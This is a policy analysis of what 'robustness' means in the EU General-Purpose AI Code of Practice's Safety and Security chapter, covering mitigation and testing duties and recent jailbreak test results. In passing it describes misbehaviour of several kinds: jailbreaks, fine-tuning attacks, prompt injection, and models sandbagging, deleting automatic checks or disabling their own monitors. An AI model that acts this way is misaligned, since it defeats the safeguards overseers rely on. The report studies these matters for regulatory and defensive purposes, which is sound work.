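# Robustness in the Safety and Security Chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

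## What is the Safety and Security chapter, and what can "robustness" mean?

The Safety and Security chapter is one of three chapters in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code over about nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, to help developers of the most advanced AI models comply with the European Union's AI Act. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to any provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on "systemic risk".

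### The legal duties behind the chapter

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market has duties under the Act, and the duties are heavier if the model has systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (the model's developer, the firms that build on the model, and the people who use their products).

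The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways a model can enter this class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or is about to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue in the notification that the model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are still subject to the systemic-risk duties.

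Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, sets out those duties. Providers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level and the sources of those risks. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Article covers all this in a few lines, and CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that the phrase "assess and mitigate" leaves a provider unsure what to do in practice. The chapter explains what to do through ten Commitments, which are divided into more detailed Measures.

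A provider that signs the Code, called a Signatory, may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. CSET wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a Signatory complies. This goes further than Article 55, which attaches the presumption to harmonised standards and treats codes of practice only as a means of demonstrating compliance. The Commission claims less than CSET does. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it has confirmed the Code as an adequate tool, and it promises Signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the Code alone does not guarantee compliance.

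Providers may also decline to sign the Code and show compliance by "alternative adequate means". GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. The chapter's meaning of "robust" therefore matters to non-signatories too.

Since the Code was published, EU legislators have amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged, and the consolidated text in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* keeps the earlier wording on codes and standards. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

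In a statement that accompanies the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. This assumption helps to explain how demanding the chapter is. The chairs also warned that the compute threshold might soon stop distinguishing frontier models from others, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

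### The risk process, step by step

A Signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes how it will assess and mitigate risks, what level of risk it will accept and who in the company is responsible. It then takes each model through a cycle of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and mitigating them. For example, a provider might train a new model that turns out to be very good at biology.

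Identification comes first (Commitment 2). The Signatory lists the systemic risks that could stem from the model, looking at public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else it finds, it must include four risks that the chapter specifies:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
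- large-scale cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The Signatory writes scenarios for each risk. In the invented case, one scenario might involve a person with a little laboratory training asking the model how to grow a dangerous pathogen.

When identifying possible sources of risk, the Signatory has to consider the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as inventing a source when it lacks the answer. An affordance is something the model's configuration and setting let it do, such as running code because the provider has connected it to a computer.

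The next step is analysis (Commitment 3). The Signatory gathers information that does not depend on the particular model, from scientific literature, incident databases or expert interviews. It also evaluates the model itself, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. For the biology model, evaluators might run a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators have a chance of finding unexpected behaviour. The final estimate can be a number or a grade such as "moderate". After release, the Signatory monitors the model in use and adds the evidence to the same analysis.

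The Signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4). For each of the four specified risks, it must have defined risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on the model's capabilities and, if the Signatory wishes, its propensities or other metrics. It applies these tiers with a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and mitigations can fail. The Signatory sets the tiers itself, which CSET saw as a weakness because companies and the public may tolerate different levels of risk. CSET also saw a benefit, since a company that has fixed its criteria in advance cannot easily loosen them just before a launch. The Signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

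If the biology model fails that test, the provider must apply mitigations. Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) change what the model does or who can access it. For example, the provider might train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, or limit access to vetted users. Measure 5.1, which is part of this commitment, contains the chapter's requirement of robustness "under adversarial pressure". Security mitigations (Commitment 6) protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, including attempts by the model to copy itself out of secure storage.

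After mitigating the risks, the Signatory identifies and assesses them again. If its new filter stops polite testers but not persistent users, a reassessment that relies on polite testers will underestimate the risk, and the Signatory will release a model whose risk is still unacceptable by the Signatory's own criteria.

The Signatory reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report (Commitment 7). The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also contains the evaluation results, describes the mitigations and their limitations, and specifies how the provider intends the model to operate. Providers file both the Framework and the Model Report through a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office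 should normally have the report by the time the model reaches the market, but a Signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

A Signatory must complete the full cycle before placing a model on the market, and again when something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a new set of tools for the model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full cycles, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it has set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute.

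### Three meanings of "robustness"

In engineering, something is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. To apply this definition to an AI model, one has to specify which conditions change and what has to keep working. Researchers have done so in several ways, and the AI Act uses the word in its own way in its rules for high-risk systems. Three meanings matter for understanding the chapter.

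Safeguard robustness is the degree to which mitigations keep working when someone tries to defeat them. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but supply the recipe when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. Rewording a request in this way is called jailbreaking. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker instead trains the model further until it no longer refuses. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and use tools, cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the recipient.

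Robustness to distribution shift concerns how a model copes when the inputs or settings it meets in use differ from the range it met in training (the "distribution"). This change can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a model trained to sort typed customer complaints might send them to the wrong department when the company starts feeding it transcripts of telephone calls, which are full of misheard words. Qi and colleagues describe the same hazard in agents that learn only from stored records of past decisions. Such agents appeal to hospitals because they learn without experimenting on patients, but they may behave unpredictably if their working environment differs even slightly from the records.

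The third meaning, stability of objectives, is the degree to which a model keeps pursuing the intended goal in new settings, over long tasks and after further training. In the standard example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, in this case for getting the coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully but kept going to the end of the level, often leaving the coin behind.

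This happened because the coin was always at the end of the training levels. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" therefore earned exactly the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the designers' intended goal over the one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent still avoided obstacles, so it had not merely become incompetent. The experiment used a small game-playing network, so it demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about how often today's language models fail in this way.

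The two overlap, since moving the coin is itself a distribution shift, and on a broad definition the CoinRun failure is a failure of robustness to that shift. They are worth keeping apart because they call for different tests. A tester who checked only whether the agent could cross unfamiliar levels without dying would have rated it highly without learning whether it was seeking the coin. Fine-tuning is similarly hard to classify, because the same technical operation can fall under either heading. It is a matter of safeguard robustness when an outsider retrains a model to remove its refusals, and of stability when the provider retrains it for an innocent purpose and its goals drift.

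A model can do well on any one of these tests and badly on another. A coding assistant might withstand a month of attempted jailbreaks, then delete a program's automatic checks when an ordinary customer asks it to repair the program so that it passes them. The jailbreak tests would not have revealed this problem, because they measured refusals. A second model might pursue its intended goals faithfully in every setting its developers try, but have weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that anyone can download. Its conduct in those settings is no evidence that its refusals will survive an outsider's fine-tuning. A third model might have strong safeguards and the right goal, but still misread a badly scanned invoice and pay the wrong sum.

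Specialists do not always count the third meaning as "robustness". Qi and colleagues treat robustness and safety as their two main subjects, and value alignment, or whether a system's aims match human ones, as background. A provider's engineers could thus read a duty to be "robust" in good faith without thinking of the model's objectives, unless other parts of the chapter bring them in.

Do the chapter's mitigation duties treat robustness mainly as resistance to people trying to bypass safeguards, or do they also require the model's behaviour and objectives to remain stable when nobody is attacking it?

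## What does the chapter require of safety mitigations?

The chapter's rules on safety mitigations are in one Commitment, which has a single Measure. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires "safety mitigations that are appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of this pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Signatories must also take account of the model's "release and distribution strategy". The Measure then lists eight example mitigations.

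Neither "robust" nor "robustness" appears anywhere else in the chapter, including the recitals, glossary and appendices. (The chapter also has diagrams, but according to their captions the text takes precedence.) "Adversarial pressure" occurs once more, in the appendix on testing mitigations, with the same two examples. Readers therefore have no second use of "robust" to help them judge how broadly the drafters understood it. There is also no official French or German version to consult, because the EU officially published the Code only in English, as the Future of Life Institute notes beside its own machine translations.

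The glossary has no entry for "robust", "adversarial pressure" or "safeguard". It identifies safety mitigations only as the measures under Commitment 5, separate from security mitigations (Commitment 6) and governance mitigations (Commitments 1 and 7 to 10). The recital on interpretation helps somewhat, because under it Signatories agree to read every Measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and in line with any guidance from the AI Office.

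### What has to be robust

Measure 5.1 uses "robust" to describe the mitigations, not the model. The difference is large when a provider relies on a separate program to screen the model's answers, because the program has to withstand attack but the model may be as easy to mislead as before. There is hardly any difference when a provider trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the mitigation is then the model's own behaviour and is robust only if the model keeps refusing. The wording alone therefore does not limit the duty to barriers around the model.

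The duty also starts before release. Commitment 5 covers "the entire model lifecycle", which under the recitals includes development before a model reaches the market. A company that uses a powerful new model only among its own staff still has to keep the risks acceptable.

### "Appropriate" and "including"

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may meet this standard with best practice (what providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk generally accept as working best), the more advanced state of the art, or something newer still. The recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

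In the chapter, "including" introduces a set that is not exhaustive but is "the minimum required by the term referred to", whereas in everyday English it often introduces an illustration. The term in Measure 5.1 is "appropriate", so a mitigation that fails under adversarial pressure is not appropriate, however well it works on ordinary users. Because the set is not exhaustive, a mitigation that withstands every attack may still be inappropriate for another reason.

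Suppose a provider builds a filter to stop its model from helping people grow dangerous pathogens. Professional testers spend months trying to trick the filter with typed requests and fail. A student then uploads a photograph of handwritten notes, with no intention of evading the filter, and the model answers a dangerous question in them because the filter reads only typed text. The filter was robust against the testers' attempts, but it would still fail the definition of "appropriate" because it was unsuitable for its purpose.

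How far this reasoning extends depends partly on the end of the glossary entry, under which the listed item is also "indicative of further items". A provider could argue that these further items must resemble the listed one, and so cover other kinds of attack but not accidents. The AI Office could reply that the set consists of whatever makes a mitigation appropriate, including anything the mitigation needs to achieve its purpose. The AI Office's reading fits the glossary better, because the entry for "appropriate" refers to purpose and does not mention attackers. It would be harder to enforce, though, because the AI Office would first have to show that a mitigation that failed without an attacker was unsuitable for the risk in question, whereas for a jailbreak it can rely on the express words of Measure 5.1.

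The chapter introduces fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking with "e.g.", so they are examples, not a minimum. Other attacks can count, and a provider whose customers cannot retrain the model could reasonably put little effort into defending against fine-tuning by customers. The eight mitigations, joined by "and/or", are also examples, and a provider may choose others. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a guide for industry professionals, reproduces the eight examples in its summary of Measure 5.1 but omits the clause on robustness. A compliance officer who relied on that summary would not learn that robustness is compulsory.

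### How robust is "sufficiently robust"?

Measure 5.1 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed. The nearest thing to a standard is the purpose of Commitment 5, to ensure that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Acceptability depends on the provider's own criteria and safety margin, and the margin must allow for someone circumventing, deactivating or subverting the mitigations. Mitigations are therefore robust enough if the remaining risk, after a realistic allowance for their failure, is within the provider's own limits.

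A success rate alone would not settle this, because a provider also has to consider how persistent its attackers are and what they would gain. If a filter stops 95 out of every 100 disguised requests, someone who tries once has a 5% chance of getting through, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of more than 99% of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and providers can suspend their accounts, but the example shows why persistence matters. What attackers would gain matters too, because five leaked answers about making a nerve agent leave far more risk than five about picking a lock.

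The required strength also depends on how much of the provider's safety argument rests on the mitigation. If a model knows little about pathogens, a modest filter may be enough, because breaking it yields little. If the model could guide a novice through the work and only the filter prevents this, the filter has to be very strong. This is consistent with the recital on proportionality, which says that the scrutiny of a risk should match its size. Measure 5.1 refers to mitigations in the plural and leaves open whether each one must be robust or only the combination. The purpose of the Commitment and ordinary industry practice both support judging the combination. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced-model developers, its members typically use several layers of protection, and a model with better-trained behaviour may need fewer restrictions on access.

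The AI Office can partly check a provider's answer through the Model Report, which must explain how the safety mitigations fulfil Measure 5.1. The report must also compare the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. The gap between the two estimates indicates how much the provider is relying on its mitigations.

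The rules on security mitigations define the attacker much more specifically than the rules on safety mitigations do. A Signatory must set a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors it will protect the model against, and these must include what the glossary calls "non-state external threats". The glossary describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations, has no equivalent requirement. The closest one applies to model testing, where the provider must match the skills of the "misuse actors" relevant to its risk scenarios. But the provider writes those scenarios, so two companies with similar models could prepare for quite different attackers, such as a curious amateur and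 a well-funded laboratory team, and each could claim that its mitigations were sufficiently robust.

In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss saw a similar problem with the risk frameworks that Signatories must write. The final Code gives less detail than earlier drafts on what goes into a framework and relies more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping providers will reach a consensus among themselves, and found "a lack of clarity" in the meantime. The Code also sets no common standard for "sufficiently", though one might emerge as the AI Office compares Model Reports.

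### Who applies the pressure?

The two examples in Measure 5.1 suggest two kinds of adversary. The one who jailbreaks a model is usually a user typing requests. Such a user can reword a request or, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, break it into steps. If the user spreads harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous task over several accounts, a filter that is itself a language model can also miss the task, and the provider then has to recognise a pattern across conversations.

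The Forum reports that harmful fine-tuning can rapidly undo safety training, sometimes with only dozens of example requests and answers. It can also restore knowledge that a provider has tried to remove from a finished model. An attacker may not need direct access to the model's weights, because some companies offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and the company retrains the model on its own servers. The Forum therefore suggests that these companies screen customers or their data, and compare the model's safety before and after the training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for evaluating models with and without their safeguards, treats changes to weights as a threat exclusive to models with public weights. Its reason is that users of other models cannot reach the weights, which is true of direct access but does not account for fine-tuning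 services.

An adversary can also attack a model indirectly, by planting instructions in a web page, document or email for someone else's AI assistant to read. Specialists call this prompt injection, and the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Qi and colleagues cite is an example. The chapter does not mention prompt injection but does not exclude it either, since its examples of adversarial pressure are open-ended. Still, the wording fits some cases better than others.

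If a hidden instruction gets an assistant to write malicious code that it would refuse to write for its user, the attacker has defeated a mitigation, and Measure 5.1 applies as it does to a jailbreak. If the instruction makes the assistant forward its user's private files to a stranger, the attacker may not have bypassed any refusal, because the user wants the assistant to read files and send email, just not on an attacker's behalf. The provider would be responsible for this under Measure 5.1 only if it contributed to a systemic risk, for example by letting an attacker take over thousands of assistants for a cyber-attack. Having no mitigation against planted instructions would then be hard to call appropriate. The recitals support this view, since assessment and mitigation should cover, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the other software into which companies may build the model.

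Prompt injection also makes attacks harder to distinguish from faults in the model's own conduct. The Frontier Model Forum describes Meta's AlignmentCheck, a tool that examines an assistant's written reasoning for signs that planted text has diverted it from the user's request. An outsider causes the failure, but the model ends up pursuing the wrong aim, so a provider might discover the failure with the methods it uses to look for misaligned behaviour.

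"Adversarial pressure" seems to require someone who intends to cause harm, or at least to get round the mitigation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* lists "foreseeable accidents" separately from adversarial pressure and recommends that developers prepare for both. The distinction matters particularly for fine-tuning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that harmless and widely used training data can also weaken a model's refusals. A law firm that adapts a model to its contracts might therefore cause the same damage as a saboteur without intending to. A provider that foresees this would have to deal with it because the chapter requires mitigations to be appropriate, not because it mentions adversarial pressure.

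### Hosted models and downloadable models

Which of these adversaries a provider needs to guard against depends on how it releases the model. Many companies offer their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. The company can screen inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. An attacker has to work through the API unless they steal the model or use a fine-tuning service.

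If the company publishes the model's parameters (its weights) for download, it loses most of these controls. Tse and colleagues explain that a developer can no longer observe how people use the model, trace misuse to its source or withdraw the release. Anyone with the skill can remove the safety features and share the altered copy, so many people can use the result of one successful attack. Corrections work only if the people who hold copies choose to install them. The largest models are harder for attackers to exploit because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the misuse risk from frontier models.

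Suppose two companies have equally capable models and rely on the same refusal training and output filter. One offers its model through an API and controls the filter, so a user who jailbreaks the refusals still has to get the answer past it. The other publishes its model's weights and can supply the filter as a separate program, but a malicious user won't install it and can remove the refusals by further training. The same mitigations could therefore be sufficiently robust for the hosted model but useless for the published one.

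The rest of the chapter does not support reading "taking into account" as a concession that excuses providers of open weights from maintaining controls that their release method makes impossible. A Signatory may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, whatever the release method. The appendix on sources of systemic risk lists both "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". If mitigations will not survive publication of the weights, the provider's options under Commitment 4 include restricting the release or not releasing the model. It could still publish the weights if it could show that the risks would be acceptable even after an attacker had removed every refusal, for example because the model was not capable enough to help with a serious attack.

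The timing of the decision also matters. Commitment 4 provides for withdrawing or recalling a model whose risks turn out to be unacceptable, but a company cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already saved. Security duties under Commitment 6 end when the provider makes the parameters publicly available, since there is no longer anything to steal. From then on, the provider must rely on safety mitigations alone. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set a different safety margin for open-weight models and respond earlier to signs of dangerous capability. The chapter has no separate margin for these models, but a provider that applied the required margin honestly would reach much the same result.

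Some mitigations last better than others after publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, found that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Filtering helps because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, rather than just change the model's behaviour to restore answers it refuses. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious about the method, since an attacker can provide that knowledge in a prompt or through further training, and a model can sometimes work out dangerous information from harmless pieces. Filtering therefore makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

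*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, describes the Code as encouraging developers of these models to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users. That is a reasonable account of where the effort has to go, but the paper also suggests that the Code's technical safety measures apply to all general-purpose models, whereas this chapter covers only those with systemic risk. Providers of open-weight models also keep some duties after release, including monitoring the model in use. The chapter suggests methods such as watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of how people are using it.

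### The eight example mitigations

The table below groups the examples in Measure 5.1 by whether the harm would begin with a person trying to misuse the model, with the model's own conduct, or with either. The measure does not sort them by the problem they address. The second column gives a possible application of each example.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | What a provider might do | What it addresses |
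|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Remove instructions for making weapons, or examples that teach misleading reasoning | Both |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Block a request for a toxin recipe, or stop an assistant before it deletes files without permission | Both |
| Changing the model's behaviour | Train the model to refuse certain requests, or to ask before taking risky actions | Both |
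| Staging access to the model | Admit vetted users first and delay publication of the parameters | Outsiders |
| Offering tools for other actors | Supply a detector for malicious code, or one for unexpected behaviour by a model | Both |
| High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees | Prove that the model will stay within a stated limit under stated conditions | The model's own behaviour |
| Safe ecosystems of AI agents | Give each agent an identifier, so that others can recognise an impostor or report a faulty agent | Both |
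| Other emerging mitigations | Make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, or stop the model from disabling its other safeguards | The model's own behaviour |

Several of these placements are open to argument. The chapter illustrates behavioural change with refusals and unhelpful answers, which mainly defend against people who ask for dangerous things. But the Frontier Model Forum groups refusals with training a model to keep appropriate goals when it works on its own, and the chapter's general wording, "changing the model behaviour in the interests of safety", covers both. The chapter illustrates data filtering with the removal of data that could produce "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and it is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model actually reached the answer. This example concerns a tendency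 of the model, whoever is using it, rather than outsiders' access to knowledge.

Filters on inputs and outputs belong in the "both" category because they can catch a harmful action whether a user asked for it or the model took it unprompted, though they do not change what the model is inclined to do. The Forum says developers can apply such methods to both misuse and misalignment. Staged access is the only example the chapter describes entirely in terms of who may use the model and when, but a gradual release can also reveal odd behaviour by the model while few people depend on it.

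Any of these mitigations that a provider adopts must withstand adversarial pressure, including those meant for the model's own conduct. For instance, a provider might monitor an assistant's chain of thought for signs that the assistant is hiding something from its user. To meet the "adversarial pressure" requirement, the provider would have to check whether an outsider could defeat the monitor, perhaps with a prompt that makes the assistant write its reasoning in a form the monitor cannot read. The mitigation must also be "appropriate", so the provider would have to check whether the monitor detects concealment when no outsider is involved. A monitor that failed either check would not meet Measure 5.1.

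## How must a provider show that its mitigations hold?

A provider that calls its filter or monitor robust must support the claim with tests. Appendix 3.3 of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, sets the rules for these tests. The rules apply to the model evaluations in each full risk cycle, but not to the lighter evaluations between cycles.

### What the tests must cover

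The more a provider relies on a mitigation when deciding to accept a risk, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. For example, a model without safeguards might be able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, and its provider might consider the risk acceptable only because a filter blocks the relevant answers. The provider must then test the filter on many kinds of request and try hard to defeat it on each kind. Before that, it must evaluate the model without the filter to find out how much depends on the filter.

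Heavy reliance on mitigations is no longer unusual. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Under Appendix 3.3, the depth of testing depends on how much the provider relies on "specific mitigations". A provider whose argument relies mostly on one layer would therefore have to test that layer separately, even if Measure 5.1 requires only the combination of layers to be robust.

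The tests must include adversarial pressure, so attacks are a compulsory part of them but not necessarily the whole.

The provider must also consider how far its mitigations work as planned. For the filter, this means checking that it blocks undisguised dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that some malicious requests got a direct answer without any jailbreak.

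The provider must also consider how far the mitigations are or have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The glossary does not define these verbs. In ordinary English, an attacker circumvents a filter by getting past it while it is running, and deactivates it by switching it off, which anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer can do. Subverting it would mean making it work wrongly from within, perhaps by corrupting its training data. The wording is not limited to human attackers. One of the example mitigations in Measure 5.1 is a defence against "a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations", so a provider of an AI agent should test whether the agent can disable its own monitor. The wording also covers past failures, so a provider cannot ignore a jailbreak reported last month through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

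Finally, the provider must consider how likely the mitigations are to become more or less effective. Someone may publish a new jailbreak, or the provider may upgrade the model but not the filter. AISI points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. Tests of the filter with the old model would then be a poor guide to how it performs with the new model.

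### Who does the testing, and with what access

Appendix 3.2 governs elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. It applies to all the model evaluations in a full cycle, including the tests of mitigations. At a minimum, the provider must match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors in its risk scenarios and the setting in which it expects people to use the model, including any tools. If the invented provider's scenario includes a small group with a competent programmer, its testers would have to build software around the model as well as type requests into a chat window. If customers can retrain the model, the testers would also have to try a fine-tuning attack.

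The appendix also requires techniques that minimise deception by the model, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. For example, a model might refuse more consistently when it recognises a test than it does with real users, which would make its refusals look more robust than they are.

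The provider must give its evaluators enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed or the provider started looking early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

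Outside scrutiny continues after release. Under Measure 3.5, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if there is one, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations for the risk being evaluated. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt here too. Evaluators need the least protected version as a baseline. If that version gives a workable laboratory procedure and a jailbreak of the public version yields only a garbled one, the mitigations have removed much of the danger, but if the two answers are equally good, they have removed none of it. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

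Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe the limitations of its mitigations in the Model Report. The chapter's example is that training a model on samples of undesirable behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. The provider must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let the AI Office check the quality of the attacks used in the evaluation, because a high score against crude attacks is weak evidence that the mitigations hold.

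### What recent tests have found

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests to the same model. By December 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to get past safeguards rose sharply in some cases. AISI compared two tests for biological misuse, on models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first model, but more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the second. AISI saw much less progress outside biology, at some companies, and in models with downloadable weights. More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about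 a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the variation mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, used a more automated method in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They tried all 1,500 on four leading models in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first tested each attack on eight harmful requests per field. They tested attacks that succeeded on at least half of these on a larger set, and those that passed this second stage on 72 requests per field. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests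 in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages per jailbreak found. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, estimates the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. All the figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting the cost of a real attack.

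The attacker's skill made a large difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, fewer than 2% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, but 46% of the expert's were. Against Grok 4.5, the share rose from 6% to 77%. The expert used the same building blocks as the random search and did not tailor the attacks to any one model. A provider that had tested Gemini only with random combinations would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do. The matching rule in Appendix 3.2 should prevent this error.

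Robustness also varied by field. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and Grok 4.5 also resisted the expert's attacks in biology. FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 attack on Grok as effective in every field, which does not fit these results. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3, so xAI, its developer, had fixed that weakness. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more. An upgrade can therefore strengthen one safeguard while others stay the same or get worse, and a provider that relies on tests of the earlier version would miss this.

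Timm and colleagues probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. When they checked their automated grader against human judgements, it had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. However, they did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a universal jailbreak in their count may be less useful to a terrorist than the term suggests.

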